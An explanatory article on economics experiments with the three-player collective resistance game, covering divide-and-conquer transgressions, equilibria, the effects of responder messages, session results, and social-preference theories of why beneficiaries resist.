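# Laboratory experiments on collective resistance to divide-and-conquer rule

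## What is the game, and what would self-interested players do?

Divide-and-conquer rule is a way of keeping power over people who could end that rule if they acted together. The ruler takes from some of his subjects and gives part of the proceeds to others. Those who receive a share have a reason not to resist, and the rest cannot stop him without their help. Since the mid-2000s, economists have studied this problem in the laboratory with a game in which three people play for cash. One player, the leader, can take money from the other two, the responders, who can stop him only if both pay to do so. Some papers call it the collective resistance game and others the coordinated resistance game.

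The economists Timothy Cason of Purdue University and Vai-Lam Mui of Monash University have run much of this work. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), Cason and Mui trace their interest in the problem to research on why some countries stay poor. If a ruler can confiscate wealth without repercussions, people have little reason to produce or invest, so it matters whether citizens can deter him. Their example of a ruler who was not deterred is Mobutu, who formerly ruled the Congo. Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors had argued that divide-and-conquer tactics let rulers like him pursue ruinous policies without an effective challenge. Similar tactics are possible outside dictatorships. A defendant facing several plaintiffs can offer some of them better settlements than others, and so pay less than their claims are jointly worth. A firm negotiating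 with several unions can give one good terms and another poor ones, so that their interests diverge.

The game comes from Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that thriving markets need a political foundation that limits the state's ability to confiscate wealth. That leaves open why a government strong enough to confiscate wealth would respect the limit. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, answered that officials must have an interest in respecting it, which depends on what citizens would do if they did not. He therefore treated the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ, because an abuse that hurts one group may leave another unharmed or better off. He applied the idea to pacts between elites, divided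 societies and the Glorious Revolution in seventeenth-century England.

In the model, the leader moves first. He can leave both responders alone or commit a transgression, which takes money from one or both of them. In a divide-and-conquer transgression, he takes from one responder (the victim) and gives the other (the beneficiary) a share. The two responders see his choice and then simultaneously decide whether to challenge it, which costs money, or acquiesce. A transgression fails only if both challenge, which is called joint resistance.

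Weingast was mainly interested in what happens when the same people play this game repeatedly, because responders can then use trigger strategies (each cooperates until the other fails to, then never cooperates again). Responders can't use these strategies in a game played only once, and the experiments take that single game as their benchmark.

### How the experiment runs

The experiments follow the standard method of experimental economics. Researchers recruit volunteers, usually students, explain the rules, and pay them according to the decisions that they and the others in their group make. Many people would say in a survey, at no cost to themselves, that they would stand up for a stranger, so the experiments make challengers give up some of their own money.

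Cason and Mui recruited students at Purdue, in Indiana, and at Monash, in Australia, through e-mails, a web page and classroom announcements. Each student took part in only one session. Participants earned "experimental francs" in every period, and at the end the researchers converted the total into dollars at a rate they had fixed before collecting any data. Participants typically earned US$25 to US$40 at Purdue and A$30 to A$60 at Monash, for sessions that lasted between an hour and a quarter and two and a half hours. These sums are enough to matter to a student for an afternoon, but they are far less than a citizen risks by opposing a government.

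The instructions used neutral wording. "Person 1" chose an "earnings square" marked A, B, C or D, which represented the leader's decision whether to take and from whom. "Persons 2 and 3" then each picked X or Y, which represented the decision to challenge or acquiesce. Neutral wording is meant to keep participants from playing a role, since someone who reads that she is a citizen under a tyrant may resist because she thinks she is expected to. But it also removes some of the indignation that a real confiscation would arouse, so the experiments may understate resistance.

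People knew the members of their group only by these numbers, so nobody could retaliate after the session. At the end of each period, all three learned what each had chosen and earned, and they copied their choices and their own earnings onto a paper record sheet. Roles were fixed for the whole session, so a victim could never expect to become a leader and do the same to the old one.

People seldom understand a game fully on their first try, so a single encounter is hard to study. Experimenters therefore use random matching. They regroup participants every period, so that everyone gains practice while each encounter stays close to a one-off. In Cason and Mui's sessions, nine people played for 50 periods, three as leaders and six as responders. Leaders do meet the same pair of responders more than once, since six responders can form 15 pairs and a given leader should meet each pair about three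 times. But he cannot tell when this happens, and he cannot reward or punish a particular person for what she did earlier.

Because the pool is small, the 150 decisions that three leaders make in a session, 50 each, are not independent pieces of evidence. If two responders defeat a leader in period 4, he may become cautious. The responders he meets next then see less taking, which affects how they treat the other two leaders. Only separate sessions are independent of one another, so the cautious procedure is to reduce each session to one number, such as the share of transgressions that met joint resistance, and compare those numbers. Cason and Mui also leave the first 20 periods out of the session averages, because people are still learning then. They ran eight sessions of each of their two random-matching treatments, one in which responders could send each other messages and one in which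 they could not. The comparison between the treatments therefore uses 16 numbers, drawn from 144 participants.

One objection to these experiments is that Weingast's citizens are whole groups, while the responders in the laboratory are individual students. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, tested whether this matters by putting a group in every role. When the same players met repeatedly, groups and individuals transgressed and resisted at the same rates. This answers only part of the objection, because a group sitting together in a laboratory can agree on a choice much more easily than a region or a social class can.

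### The payoffs

If the leader takes nothing and nobody challenges him, he earns 6 and each responder earns 8. He can take 6 from a responder, but half of it is destroyed, so he gains only 3. If he takes from both, he ends up with 12 and each of them with 2. If he divides and conquers, he takes 6 from one responder, keeps 2 of the remaining 3, and gives 1 to the other responder. He then has 8, the victim has 2, and the beneficiary has 9.

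A challenge costs the challenger 1 whether or not it succeeds. If only one responder challenges, that responder loses 1 and nothing else changes, so the leader keeps his gains. If both challenge, the leader gets nothing and each responder gets back to 8, minus the cost of challenging, for a payoff of 7. The full set of payoffs follows, in the order leader, responder A, responder B.

| Leader's choice | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
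|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transgression | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from A, share with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from B, share with A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

The right-hand column is the same in every row because two responders who act together can ruin any leader, including one who has done them no harm. A self-interested responder would never join an attack on a harmless leader, since it would cost her 1 and gain her nothing.

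Adding up the three payoffs gives the size of the pie in each case.

| Outcome | Leader | Responders together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transgression | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Successful divide-and-conquer | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Successful taking from both | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Joint resistance | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The players earn the most in total, 22, when the leader takes from neither responder. A successful transgression reduces that total by 3 if he takes from one responder and by 6 if he takes from both. Joint resistance reduces it the most, by 8, because the leader forfeits his 6 and each responder pays 1. Resistance benefits society when leaders expect it, because a leader who is sure that both responders will resist leaves them alone, and no one has to pay to resist.

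### Why the beneficiary decides the matter

Game theorists predict play by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. When one player moves before the others, theorists usually also require that every plan still be worth carrying out when its moment comes, which rules out bluffs. They find these equilibria by working backwards from the last decision, assuming that all players care only about their own money and know that the others do too.

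Suppose the leader has taken from A and shared with B, the beneficiary. If A challenges, B earns 9 by acquiescing and 7 by joining in. If A acquiesces, B earns 9 by acquiescing and 8 by challenging alone, which fails. Acquiescing therefore earns B more whatever A does, so she doesn't need to predict A's choice.

A, the victim, can predict that B will not join her. Challenging alone would leave her with 1 instead of 2, so she acquiesces too, even though she has just lost 6.

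The leader can work out both steps, so he knows that taking from one responder and sharing with the other will meet no resistance. He transgresses because this earns him 8 instead of the 6 he would get from restraint. "No transgression", the outcome with the largest total payoff, is not an equilibrium.

The condition about bluffs matters because, without it, there would be an equilibrium in which both responders vow to challenge any transgression and the leader, believing them, never transgresses. No player would gain by changing course alone, because nobody ever has to act on the vow. But if the leader did transgress, B would get 9 by acquiescing and 7 by challenging, so B would break the vow. Cason and Mui consider a beneficiary's promise to challenge not credible for the same reason.

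The three steps are not equally secure. B's choice depends only on her own payoffs, but A's also depends on how likely she thinks B is to join. If A acquiesces, she gets 2 for certain. If she challenges, she gets 7 when B joins and 1 when B does not, so challenging has the higher expected payoff whenever she puts the chance of B joining above one in six. The prediction that victims will be passive therefore requires them to be nearly certain that beneficiaries are selfish, because with a little doubt even a purely self-interested victim would challenge.

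A victim who challenges may simply hope that the other responder will too, so her challenge is weak evidence about her motives. A beneficiary who challenges gives up at least 1, and 2 if the challenge succeeds, so no belief about the other responder can make challenging profitable in a single encounter. Beneficiaries who challenge anyway either misunderstand the game or have social preferences, meaning they care about other people's payoffs or conduct as well as their own payoff.

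The bribe makes no difference if responders are strictly selfish. If the leader took 6 from A and shared nothing with B, B would keep her 8 by staying out and drop to 7 by joining A, so she would still stay out. The leader in the experiment does not have this option, because any transgression against one responder comes with a share for the other. With the share, B gives up 2 rather than 1 by helping to defeat the leader. That difference matters only if some responders are willing to give up something to resist, so the share makes most sense as a precaution against responders who are not purely self-interested.

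The responders do better as a pair if they resist. Together they hold 11 after a successful divide-and-conquer transgression and 14 after joint resistance, with A gaining 5 from resisting and B losing 2. If A could sign an enforceable contract to pay B, say, 3 for her help, A would finish with 4 instead of 2 and B with 10 instead of 9. But the rules allow neither contracts nor transfers of money. The situations the game models are similar, since a persecuted minority can seldom write an enforceable contract with the majority that profits from its persecution.

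### Taking from both responders

A leader who takes from both responders gives up the protection that a beneficiary provides. Both responders are then in the same position. A earns 2 if she acquiesces, whatever B does. Challenging earns her 7 if B also challenges and 1 if B acquiesces, so she does whatever she expects B to do.

This game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, while any of them can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both responders acquiesce and one in which both challenge, because in each case neither gains by switching alone. Both responders prefer the second, and only doubt about each other would keep them from it. The one-in-six calculation applies here as well, so a self-interested responder should challenge unless she thinks it very likely that the other will not.

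Putting the pieces together gives the three equilibria in pure strategies (those in which nobody chooses at random) that Cason and Mui list for the single encounter:

- The leader takes from both responders and neither challenges.
- The leader takes from A, shares with B, and neither challenges.
- The leader takes from B, shares with A, and neither challenges.

Which of these equilibria arises depends on whether the leader expects the responders to coordinate in the stag hunt. If he expects them to fail, he takes from both and earns 12. If he expects them to succeed, taking from both would leave him with 0, so he uses divide-and-conquer and earns 8. He earns the same whichever responder he chooses as the victim, so the last two equilibria are mirror images. The theory doesn't predict which of the three will occur, but the leader transgresses in all of them.

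Letting players randomise does not help the responders either. The stag hunt has another equilibrium, in which each responder challenges with a probability of one in six. Both then challenge together only one time in 36, so a leader who takes from both earns about 11.7 on average. Cason and Mui also say that mixed strategies do not change the main implications.

### Why talking should not help

The responders choose at the same time without communicating, and they may struggle to act together because they can't share their intentions. Experimenters can test this by adding cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and not binding. In its simplest form, each responder tells the other which of the two choices she intends to make, and then both choose as they like.

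If players are self-interested, such messages tell A nothing about what B will do after a divide-and-conquer transgression. B can announce that she will challenge, but A ignores the announcement, knowing that B still earns more by acquiescing. B has no particular reason to lie or to tell the truth, because she earns 9 whether or not A challenges. Theorists call an equilibrium in which messages carry no information a babbling equilibrium.

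Messages are more likely to help the responders coordinate after the leader has taken from both. A responder who plans to challenge wants the other to believe her, because her payoff rises from 1 to 7 if the other challenges too. One who plans to acquiesce gets 2 whatever the other does, so she gains nothing by falsely saying she will challenge. The other responder therefore has decent grounds to trust the message "I will challenge", and the two can reach the better equilibrium of the stag hunt.

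Even if talking solved the stag hunt completely, so that every leader who took from both responders faced joint resistance, self-interested leaders would still transgress. They would switch to divide-and-conquer, where messages have no effect, and earn 8 instead of the 6 they would get from restraint. Cason and Mui therefore predict that, among self-interested players, messages between responders might change which kind of transgression leaders choose but should not change how often leaders transgress. The results in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) contradicted this prediction.

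### What the leader stands to lose

Neither real leaders nor the students who play them can be certain that nobody will resist. The payoffs determine how much risk of resistance a leader can accept. The thresholds below are calculated from the payoff table and are not among Cason and Mui's results. They assume a risk-neutral leader, who cares only about his average earnings.

Restraint pays him a sure 6. Divide-and-conquer pays 8 if it succeeds and 0 if both responders challenge. If both challenge with probability r, he earns 8 × (1 − r) on average, which exceeds 6 when r is below 25 percent. Taking from both pays 12 × (1 − r) on average, which exceeds 6 when r is below 50 percent. This threshold is higher because the prize is bigger.

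Taking from both responders is not necessarily the leader's better choice, because responders have much more reason to resist when both are victims. If divide-and-conquer never met joint resistance, it would earn the leader 8 every time, and taking from both would earn more on average only if responders jointly resisted it less than a third of the time.

These thresholds are for joint resistance, so individuals must challenge much more often to reach them. If victims always challenged, a quarter of beneficiaries would have to join them for joint resistance to reach 25 percent. If victims challenged half the time, and beneficiaries decided independently of them, half the beneficiaries would have to challenge. A risk-averse leader would give up at a lower threshold, and one uneasy about taking other people's money might never start.

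Random matching also weakens a responder's incentive to teach leaders a lesson. A responder who pays to defeat a leader in one period has only a one-in-three chance of facing the same leader in the next, so if the leader does become more careful, most of the benefit goes to other people. The leader may well not change, however. Even if responders jointly resisted one divide-and-conquer transgression in five, where the self-interest model predicts none, the leader would still average 6.4 from transgressing, against 6 for leaving everyone alone.

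## What happens in a single encounter, with and without a simple signal?

Leaders in the laboratory could try to take from both responders for a bigger prize or choose the safer option of divide-and-conquer, which they soon settled on. In their 2012 paper, Cason and Mui tracked this choice across eight treatments, two with random matching and six in which the same three people stayed together for a while. Leaders seldom tried to take from both responders. Nearly half of these attempts came in the first ten periods, and 69 percent of those early attempts met joint resistance. After period 10, 95.5 percent of all transgressions were divide-and-conquer.

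When both responders challenge 69 percent of the time, taking from both earns the leader about 3.7 on average, compared with a certain 6 from leaving them alone, which helps explain why leaders gave it up. The responders coordinated well in the stag hunt. If they decide independently and are equally likely to challenge, each must challenge about 83 percent of the time to produce that rate. The equilibrium in which the leader takes from both and neither challenges therefore poorly predicts what people do. Most of the eight treatments kept groups together and half allowed messages, so the 69 percent is not a clean measure of single encounters.

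### Without messages

Once leaders turned to divide-and-conquer, they met little effective opposition. In the random-matching treatment without messages, they transgressed in 92.5 percent of their decisions after period 20. Divide-and-conquer transgressions met joint resistance 7.1 percent of the time.

In the later periods, leaders left both responders alone in only 54 of 720 decisions (eight sessions, each with three leaders making 30 decisions). A single session accounted for 30 of those 54, and in three other sessions no leader ever left both responders alone.

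The self-interest model is thus nearly right about leaders. It is less accurate about responders, because it predicts no challenges after a divide-and-conquer transgression. Across the eight treatments, victims challenged roughly 30 to 60 percent of the time and beneficiaries roughly 10 to 30 percent. A victim who cares only about money gains on average from challenging if the beneficiary's chance of also challenging is above one in six. The beneficiaries' rates fell on both sides of that threshold, so challenging was close to a fair bet for victims.

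Most of those challenges failed. Cason and Mui call it "mis-coordinated resistance" when one responder challenges and the other does not. In the treatments without messages, this happened after 28 to 42 percent of divide-and-conquer transgressions, depending on how the experimenters grouped people.

### With a private message after the leader's choice

A second set of 72 participants played the same game, but after the leader chose, the responders simultaneously sent each other a single message, X or Y, stating their intended choices. They then made their real choices. The leader knew about the messages but did not see them. As in the treatment without messages, six sessions took place at Monash and two at Purdue.

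The rate of transgression fell from 92.5 to 75.3 percent, and joint resistance to divide-and-conquer rose from 7.1 to 14.8 percent. These averages hide large differences between sessions. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of the eight sessions in each treatment, again excluding the first 20 periods. Each row ranks the sessions separately, so the session with the most joint resistance may not be the one with the least transgression.

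| Percent | Lowest session | Median | Highest session | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders transgressed, no messages | 66.7 | 96.1 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Leaders transgressed, private messages | 37.8 | 82.2 | 96.7 | 75.3 |
| Joint resistance, no messages | 0 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 7.1 |
| Joint resistance, private messages | 1.2 | 10.6 | 43.1 | 14.8 |

In some sessions with messages, leaders behaved almost exactly as leaders did without them. To judge whether messages made a difference overall, Cason and Mui used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every session in one treatment with every session in the other. With eight sessions per treatment, there were 64 pairs. Leaders transgressed more in the session without messages in 54 of those pairs, compared with about 32 expected by chance. If messages did nothing to reduce transgression, the chance of so lopsided a result would be below 5 percent.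 Rigdon and Smith later repeated the comparison and, according to Cason and Mui, also found that communication reduces transgression.

The evidence for a rise in joint resistance is weaker, even though the average doubled. The same count of pairs from the session figures gives higher joint resistance with messages in 44 pairs, lower in 19 and equal in one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Cason and Mui claim a significant rise in joint resistance for two of the treatments in which the same people met repeatedly, but not for this one.

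Messages moved money from leaders to responders and added little to the total. Treating every transgression as divide-and-conquer and ignoring the cost of lone challenges, the payoff table implies that the leader's average falls from about 7.3 to 6.6 per period, and the two responders' joint earnings rise from about 11.6 to 12.6. The group's total rises only from about 18.9 to 19.2. Each transgression that a leader decides against adds 3 to the total, but each act of joint resistance leaves the group 5 worse off than letting the transgression stand would. Messages led to more of both, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

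### How the signal worked

Cason and Mui sorted the 890 divide-and-conquer transgressions in the message treatment by what the two responders had told each other.

| Who signalled resistance | Transgressions | Met joint resistance | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither responder | 141 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the victim | 443 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Only the beneficiary | 78 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Both responders | 228 | 110 | 48.2 |

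Victims signalled resistance about three-quarters of the time, so their messages were not very informative. Beneficiaries did so about a third of the time, and joint resistance depended almost entirely on their signals. Of the 124 cases of joint resistance, 119 followed a signal of resistance from the beneficiary. The other 5 came from the 584 transgressions in which the beneficiary signalled that she would acquiesce.

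In the most common exchange, half of the total, the victim signalled that she would resist and the beneficiary signalled that she would not. Most of these victims then seem to have decided not to resist. Cason and Mui estimated how each person's choices varied with the messages, comparing people with themselves so that a few stubborn individuals could not drive the result. When only the victim signalled resistance, neither player was detectably more likely to challenge than in pairs where neither had signalled it. When only the beneficiary signalled resistance, the odds of a challenge were about four times as high for the victim and nearly six times as high for the beneficiary. When both did, the odds were about 55 times as high for victims and 25 times as high for beneficiaries.

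This goes against the argument that a beneficiary's words are worthless because she earns more by acquiescing whatever she has said. Cason and Mui explain the result by supposing that responders are of two types. One type cares only about money, and the other also dislikes seeing the leader profit from a transgression. Each responder knows her own type but not the other's. If beneficiaries of the second type are common enough and dislike the leader's gain strongly enough, the single encounter has an equilibrium in which messages carry information:

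- Every victim signals resistance.
- A beneficiary who wants the leader defeated signals resistance, and one who cares only about money signals that she will acquiesce.
- The victim and the beneficiary who wants the leader defeated both challenge if both have signalled resistance, and otherwise acquiesce.

The beneficiaries have reason to be truthful here. A beneficiary who wants the leader defeated needs the victim to challenge too, and a false message would discourage the victim from doing so. If she would rather keep her share, she gains nothing by encouraging the victim to resist.

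The participants followed this pattern loosely. In the equilibrium, two responders who both signal resistance always resist, but in the laboratory at least one of them went back on her message in 118 of 228 such cases. A quarter of the victims' messages signaled acquiescence, a signal no victim sends in the equilibrium. Cason and Mui's model also allows a babbling equilibrium, in which messages are ignored, and the participants may have differed in how much they believed them.

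A victim was still right to take a beneficiary's promise seriously. If the two resisted together 48 percent of the time when both had signalled that they would, the beneficiary must have kept her word at least that often. The victim would therefore earn at least 3.9 on average by challenging, compared with 2 by acquiescing.

Communication also reduced wasted challenges by victims. Mis-coordinated resistance ranged from 28 to 42 percent without communication and from 22 to 29 percent with it. Cason and Mui found that this was not only because people learned about one another over time. The drop was significant even in the first period of a match, before anyone could have learned from the others' earlier choices in that group, under both random matching and each kind of repeated play.

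### Why did some leaders hold back?

Joint resistance rose to only 14.8 percent, well below the 25 percent at which transgression and restraint would be equally profitable. A leader averaged 6.8 from transgressing, against 6 from restraint. Yet leaders in the message treatment left the responders alone in about a quarter of their decisions, three times as often as leaders without messages.

In one session, leaders had good reason not to transgress. Joint resistance reached 43.1 percent, and at that rate a leader averages only about 4.6 from a divide-and-conquer transgression. In another session it was 24.3 percent, almost exactly the rate at which leaders earn the same on average whether or not they transgress. In the other six, transgression was clearly profitable on average.

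But no leader knew the average for his session. He saw only what happened in his own groups. If each transgression has a 14.8 percent chance of meeting joint resistance, about one leader in six will, by chance, be defeated at least twice in his first five attempts. Such a leader might reasonably conclude that resistance is far more common than it is. If he then stops transgressing, he no longer sees how responders react, so he has little chance of correcting the mistake.

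Leaders may also dislike risk. Economists often model mild risk aversion by assuming that people value an amount of money by its square root. A leader who did so would give up once joint resistance passed about 13 percent, which is below what leaders faced. But the leaders made 50 such decisions and were paid for all of them. Luck mostly evens out over that many small gambles, so someone who thought about the session as a whole would have little reason to be so cautious.

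Some leaders may have been uneasy about taking other people's money. That could account for part of the restraint in both treatments, including the 7.5 percent of decisions in which leaders held back although responders could not communicate. But unease does not readily explain the difference between the treatments, since taking 6 from a stranger is no worse when she can send an X or a Y to someone else. The leader could not see the messages, so responders could not use them to reproach him. The messages could, however, change how much resistance he met and how much he expected. Leaders knew that the responders were in contact, and some may have expected them to use that contact more effectively than they did.

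### When the leader can read the messages

Cason and Mui's 2007 article also reports what happened when responders sent their messages before the leader made his decision. Communication raised the share of decisions without a transgression from 7 percent to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on when the messages were sent. The 37 percent must be for messages sent before the decision, because their later figures show that leaders transgressed 75.3 percent of the time when messages came after it.

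A responder who writes before the leader acts does not know whether she will be the victim or the beneficiary, so she can only say how she would respond. Her message can also work as a warning if the leader sees it. A responder who writes afterward knows her role and is answering a particular transgression.

Responders did send different messages when leaders could observe them, and leaders used the messages to decide whom to take from. The payoffs suggest that a careful leader would take from the more defiant responder. Suppose A says that she will challenge and B says that she will acquiesce. If the leader takes from A and shares with B, A's challenge harms him only if B joins in. If he takes from B and shares with A, his safety depends on the more defiant responder being content with her share. Cason and Mui found a similar tendency in groups that stayed together, where leaders often took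 from a beneficiary who had just challenged them.

If leaders reason in this way, a leader who sees both responders announce that they will resist may leave them alone, because neither is a safe choice to receive a share. But a responder who announces it alone marks herself as the victim, while one who sounds compliant improves her chance of receiving a share. Each therefore has a reason to sound more submissive than she is, and if both do so, the leader has no reason to fear resistance from either.

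Even so, leaders held back most often in the treatment with early messages, which is a little surprising because knowing who would resist ought to help them. One possible reason is that a threat has more effect on someone who hears it before acting. Another is that in some pairs both members said they would resist, and the leader believed them. The messages that leaders could use were also the early ones, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of visibility and timing. Because the sessions in the table are so uneven, the gap of 12 percentage points between the two treatments may also be partly due to chance.

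In the 2012 paper, Cason and Mui argue that political and organisational leaders have an incentive to make their subordinates' communication observable so that they can single out those who resist. They mention a Chinese rule that required microblog users to prove their identity with official documents before posting, and an American lawsuit over whether employees could use company e-mail to promote union activity. The 2007 experiment partly supports this argument. Leaders did use visible messages against particular people, but they did not transgress more often than leaders who could not see messages. This may be partly because random matching kept leaders from finding the sender of a defiant message again in later periods, whereas a government that knows who wrote a post can punish that person later.

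### How single is a single encounter?

The reported averages leave out the early periods, so they describe experienced players who know what strangers in their session tend to do. Someone facing a divide-and-conquer offer for the first time might resist more, because she has not yet learned how often resistance fails, or less, because she has not yet seen it succeed.

Cason and colleagues (2025), in *Ideological polarization and collective resistance*, registered a plan for an experiment that comes closer to a true single encounter. Each participant decides once. Responders say in advance what they would do after each choice the leader could make, and the computer applies the answer that matches the leader's actual choice. The plan calls for 900 participants in 300 groups of three. Before the experiment, a survey asks American citizens about immigration, gender, LGBTQ rights, climate change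 and the distribution of income and wealth, and the experimenters group people who consider the same issue most important.

In some groups, the two responders agree on that issue and the leader takes the opposite view, while in others the leader agrees with one responder against the other. Half of the groups learn how their views compare, so the experimenters can test whether knowing about a shared opinion makes responders more willing to stand together, or makes one of them more willing to side with the leader. Cason and colleagues used the 2007 results to decide how many groups they needed, assuming that restraint by leaders would differ by about 15 percentage points between treatments. They also planned a pilot to test that assumption, because the 2007 participants had played the game repeatedly.

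## Why do some beneficiaries resist at their own expense?

A beneficiary who helps defeat a divide-and-conquer transgression gives up money. Beneficiaries still challenged roughly 10 to 30 percent of the time across Cason and Mui's treatments, including those in which the experimenters regrouped people every period.

Economists have several theories of why people give up money in situations like this one. Each assumes that people care about something besides their own earnings, such as how equal the payoffs are or how someone has behaved. To explain why some beneficiaries resist, a theory has to imply that they prefer payoffs of 0 for the leader, 7 for the victim and 7 for themselves to payoffs of 8, 2 and 9. The calculations that follow apply the theories to these payoffs and do not come from Cason and Mui's papers.

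### Dislike of unequal payoffs

The best-known theory draws heavily on the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Second players often reject offers below a fifth of the sum, even when they play only once and never learn who the other player is. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

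The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained such behaviour in 1999 by assuming that people dislike unequal payoffs. In a group of three, their model gives each person this utility:

utility = own payoff − (α ÷ 2) × (how far the others are ahead of her, added up) − (β ÷ 2) × (how far she is ahead of the others, added up)

The number α measures how much a person minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. With only two players, the model doesn't halve these weights, so a person offered 2 out of 10 gets a utility of 2 − 6α from accepting and 0 from rejecting. She rejects if α is above one-third.

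If the beneficiary and the victim both acquiesce, the beneficiary has 9, which is 1 more than the leader and 7 more than the victim, so her utility is 9 − 4β. If both challenge, she has 7, the same as the victim and 7 more than the leader, so her utility is 7 − 3.5β. Joint resistance is better for her only if β is above 4. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, because anyone with a higher β would throw away her own money to reduce her lead over others.

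Joint resistance does little to reduce inequality because it closes the gap between the two responders by ruining the leader. The beneficiary gives up 2 francs, and her combined lead over the other two players falls only from 8 francs to 7.

Inequality aversion also doesn't explain why some leaders take nothing. A leader who takes nothing earns 6, which is 2 less than each responder. If he divides and conquers, he earns 8, which is 1 less than the beneficiary and 6 more than the victim. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and under that assumption every inequality-averse leader prefers to divide and conquer.

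Another experiment suggests that starting positions affect resistance. In *Cooperating to Resist Coercion* (Ackert, Gillette and Rider 2011), one participant could demand money from four others, who could pay into a common fund to block the demand. Participants in an earlier experiment with a similar design had resisted little. Ackert and colleagues thought this was mainly because the person making demands there began with nothing, so people who dislike inequality might have been content to let him have some money. They gave the person making demands the same starting sum as everyone else and saw more resistance. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting sums, though the explanation is plausible. The leader in Cason and Mui's game starts with less than the responders, which by this reasoning should make the responders less inclined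 to resist.

A related theory, by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, assumes that people compare their share of the total with an equal share, which is a third in this game. The beneficiary gets 47 percent of the total when both responders acquiesce and 50 percent when both challenge. Resisting costs her money and also moves her further from an equal share.

### Concern for the total and for the worst-off

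Some people care less about gaps between payoffs than about waste and hardship. Charness and Rabin proposed a model in which people value their own payoff, the group's total payoff, and the payoff of whoever has the least. Such a person might accept a smaller payoff if it made the group richer or helped its poorest member.

Concern for the total payoff and concern for the worst-off player both favor acquiescing. The total is 19 if the transgression succeeds and 14 if both responders challenge it. The worst-off player is the victim, who gets 2, if the transgression succeeds, and the leader, who gets 0, if it fails. The beneficiary's own payoff is also higher when she acquiesces, so no weighting of these three payoffs makes resistance attractive.

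A beneficiary who cares about the group resists only if she no longer counts the leader as part of it. The two responders together hold 14 when the transgression fails and 11 when it succeeds, and the poorer of the two has 7 rather than 2.

### Care for the victim, or anger at the leader

That leaves two simple motives. The beneficiary may care about the victim and ignore what happens to the leader, or she may want the leader to lose.

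Suppose first that the beneficiary values each franc the victim earns as much as w francs of her own. Acquiescing is then worth 9 + 2w to her and joint resistance is worth 7 + 7w, so she prefers resistance if w is above 0.4. That is a lot of concern for an anonymous student, though some people do give strangers that much weight. For 0.4 to be enough, she must also be nearly indifferent to the leader. Resistance costs him 8 francs and gives the victim only 5, so if she values each of his francs at even 0.1 of her own, the weight she needs to put on the victim rises to 0.56.

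Now suppose that each franc the leader earns bothers her as much as losing *a* francs of her own. Acquiescing is then worth 9 − 8*a* to her and joint resistance 7, so she prefers joint resistance if *a* is above 0.25. Anger can be weaker than sympathy and still lead her to resist, because joint resistance costs her 2 francs and him 8. The table lists all these comparisons.

| What the beneficiary values | Both acquiesce | Both challenge | She prefers joint resistance if |
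|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own payoff | 9 | 7 | Never |
| Her own payoff and equal payoffs | 9 − 4β | 7 − 3.5β | β is above 4 (the model requires less than 1) |
| The total payoff | 19 | 14 | Never |
| The lowest payoff | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Her own payoff and the victim's | 9 + 2w | 7 + 7w | w is above 0.4 |
| Her own payoff and the leader's loss | 9 − 8a | 7 | a is above 0.25 |

A beneficiary controls only her own decision, so she cannot simply choose between the two outcomes in the table. A lone challenge achieves nothing, so she needs a stronger motive when she is less sure that the victim will challenge too. Victims challenged roughly 30 to 60 percent of the time. At those rates, anger has to be worth between about 0.33 and 0.54 per franc of the leader's income for challenging to be worthwhile, and care for the victim has to be worth between about 0.44 and 0.72. An inequality-averse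 beneficiary would challenge only if β were greater than 1 plus the probability that the victim challenges, which the model rules out at any probability.

### A model with two types of responder

Cason and Mui based their explanation on anger. They adapted a model by the economists James Cox, Daniel Friedman and Steven Gjerstad, in which how much a person values someone else's income depends on how that other person has treated her or others. Cason and Mui kept only one emotion, responders' dislike of a leader who has committed a transgression. This dislike doesn't arise if the leader takes nothing, so the model doesn't predict attacks on harmless leaders.

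As in the explanation of the messages, only some people feel this dislike. Responders can't see each other's types, but everyone knows how common each type is. Leaders of both types care only about money, so the model doesn't cover leaders who hold back because taking makes them uneasy.

For joint resistance to be possible in a single encounter, the model needs two things to be true:

- The dislike must be strong enough that a beneficiary who feels it would rather earn 7 and see the leader defeated than earn 9 and see him succeed.
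- People who feel it must be common enough that a victim thinks challenging is worth the risk, even if she cares only about money.

If people value money in direct proportion to its amount, the first condition is the 0.25 threshold in the table. The second condition is that more than one person in six feels the dislike. The same one-in-six threshold applies to the victim's decision in the self-interest model.

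When both conditions hold, a beneficiary who dislikes the leader is in a stag hunt with the victim, so there are three equilibria after a divide-and-conquer transgression. In the first, everyone acquiesces. In the second, every victim and every beneficiary who dislikes the leader challenges. The third lies between them, with some people choosing at random.

When types are private, the second equilibrium is harder to reach than in an ordinary stag hunt, because the victim also has to worry that the beneficiary only wants her share.

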